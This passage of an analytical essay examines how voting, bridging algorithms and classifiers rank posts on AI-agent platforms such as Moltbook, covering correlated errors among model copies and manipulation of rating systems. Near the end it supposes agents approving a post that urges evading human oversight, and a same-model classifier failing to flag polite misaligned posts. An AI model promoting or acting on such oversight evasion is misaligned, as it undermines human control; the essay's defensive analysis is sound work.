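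Platforms for people have stricter account requirements. Meta's *Community Notes* requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. An agent platform could apply such checks to the agents' owners and give each owner one vote per post, however many agents they run. An owner with 88 agents could then not outvote 50 owners with one agent each.

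Verifying who controls an account does not show whether its votes are independent, and it cannot protect votes stored in an insecure database. Wiz was able to edit live posts on Moltbook without logging in, and questions the integrity of all votes and karma from the period when the site was exposed.

### Bridging by votes

Unlike the bridging rule in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, Community Notes looks for approval from raters who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n*, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

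predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

μ is the general tendency to approve, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, are on a single scale, and their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains.

The algorithm infers which raters are on which side from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce all past ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ and the *i* terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on the *f* terms, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. X publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met.

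Suppose 90 raters have viewpoint +1 and ten have −1, and μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. Leaving out the penalties, two notes might compare as follows:

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Broadly liked note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The divisive note has the higher average but fails the test. Applying the rule to a feed would weaken the second step for posts that succeed because one camp happened to see them first.

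Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw the notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans in particular found the algorithm's choices more helpful.

Bridging is slow. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. The penalty acts like about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

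*i*ₙ = *r̄* × *k* ÷ (*k* + 9)

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r̄* is the average approval left after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. To reach 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an *r̄* of 0.76, while a note with 100 needs only 0.44. Delay may matter less among agents, which can vote at any hour. On Moltbook, the median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds.

The method is also easy to sabotage. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Even with honest raters, the code left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under realistic conditions. When about 12% of raters always marked down notes they considered helpful, it published no helpful notes. Those raters did not need to coordinate, and on an agent platform without identity checks, one person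 could supply them all.

### When the voters are copies

A standard formula shows how much the shared mistakes of model copies reduce the value of their votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' errors. If each vote has variance σ², the average of *n* votes has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

With independent voters, the variance would be σ² ÷ *n*. The votes are therefore worth

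effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 1,000 votes provide about 10 effective votes (1,000 ÷ 100.9), and 20 votes already provide about seven. Adding more votes barely helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Measured correlations are higher than 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise that to only about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Better methods of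 combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

Blind voting prevents agents from copying each other but does not remove the errors they share. Suppose 600 of 1,000 blind voters approve of a post. If their errors were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, and the result would be strong evidence that the post deserves majority approval. If shared errors make the 1,000 votes equivalent to only ten independent ones, the standard error is about 16 points and the evidence is weak. The votes still accurately measure what this model likes, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the post is accurate, useful or safe.

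Another problem with bridging is that it needs voters who disagree. If every agent is a copy with similar instructions, all the viewpoints *f*ᵤ are nearly equal, so there are no opposing camps to bridge. Apart from the adjustments for generosity, *i*ₙ then becomes little more than the average vote, and a mistake that all copies share would look like broad agreement. Personas might create camps, but agents in both would still share the model's blind spots.

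Drawing voters from different models makes their votes somewhat more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models. With correlations of 0.38 within each model and 0.24 between models, 1,000 voters split equally among four models would be worth about 3.6 independent votes, compared with 2.6 for 1,000 voters on one model. Exact copies might correlate even more strongly than models with different seeds, which would make mixing more valuable. Changing the prompt's style did not eliminate shared errors either.

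Using more capable models may not help. They herded less in the song experiment, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A platform that upgraded its agents might therefore see less copying but more shared mistakes. All these correlations come from tasks with a reference answer, so votes on forum posts could be more or less correlated.

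### When agents prefer the extreme post

Blind votes, random placement and exposure correction all bring a ranking closer to independent appeal. This helps if extreme posts lead because of luck or position, but if agents prefer extreme posts even without seeing counts, the same rules will put those posts on top more reliably. In the worked example, exposure correction would rank post A first even if it were the extreme one.

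Showing popularity counts can make this worse. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that when a list ranks items by true quality and shows their popularity, the market almost surely ends in a monopoly for the best item. The best item here is the one people are most likely to choose after trying it. In a population that prefers alarming posts, that could be the most alarming one.

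Bridging helps only if voters are divided over an extreme post. It would demote a partisan attack that one camp dislikes. But a post urging agents to evade human oversight might appeal to agents that disagree about everything else, and the algorithm would then promote it as common ground.

A platform can use a classifier to score each post for toxicity or another kind of extreme content, then rank high-scoring posts lower. This rule does not depend on the voters' taste. It acts on the second step of the loop and also reduces the number of extreme posts that agents could imitate.

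Field experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues support this kind of demotion for people, though the effects on attitudes were small. The evidence from agents is indirect. *Form Without Function* reports that hard constraints on Moltbook, including content filters and limits on posting rates, changed behaviour immediately. But a filter that blocks posts is a stronger measure than demotion, and the evidence is a change over time on one platform, without a control group.

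Classifiers also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when extreme posts are rare. Suppose 10% of posts are extreme, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, it flags 80 extreme ones and 45 harmless ones, so more than a third of the demoted posts are harmless. The 20 extreme posts it misses keep their full rank.

The missed posts may be the most worrying, because misaligned posts can be polite, and detecting them would require a separate classifier. If that classifier runs on the same model as the voters, it may fail to flag the posts that they wrongly approve of. A classifier from another developer would reduce this overlap, but the correlations between model families suggest that much of it would remain.
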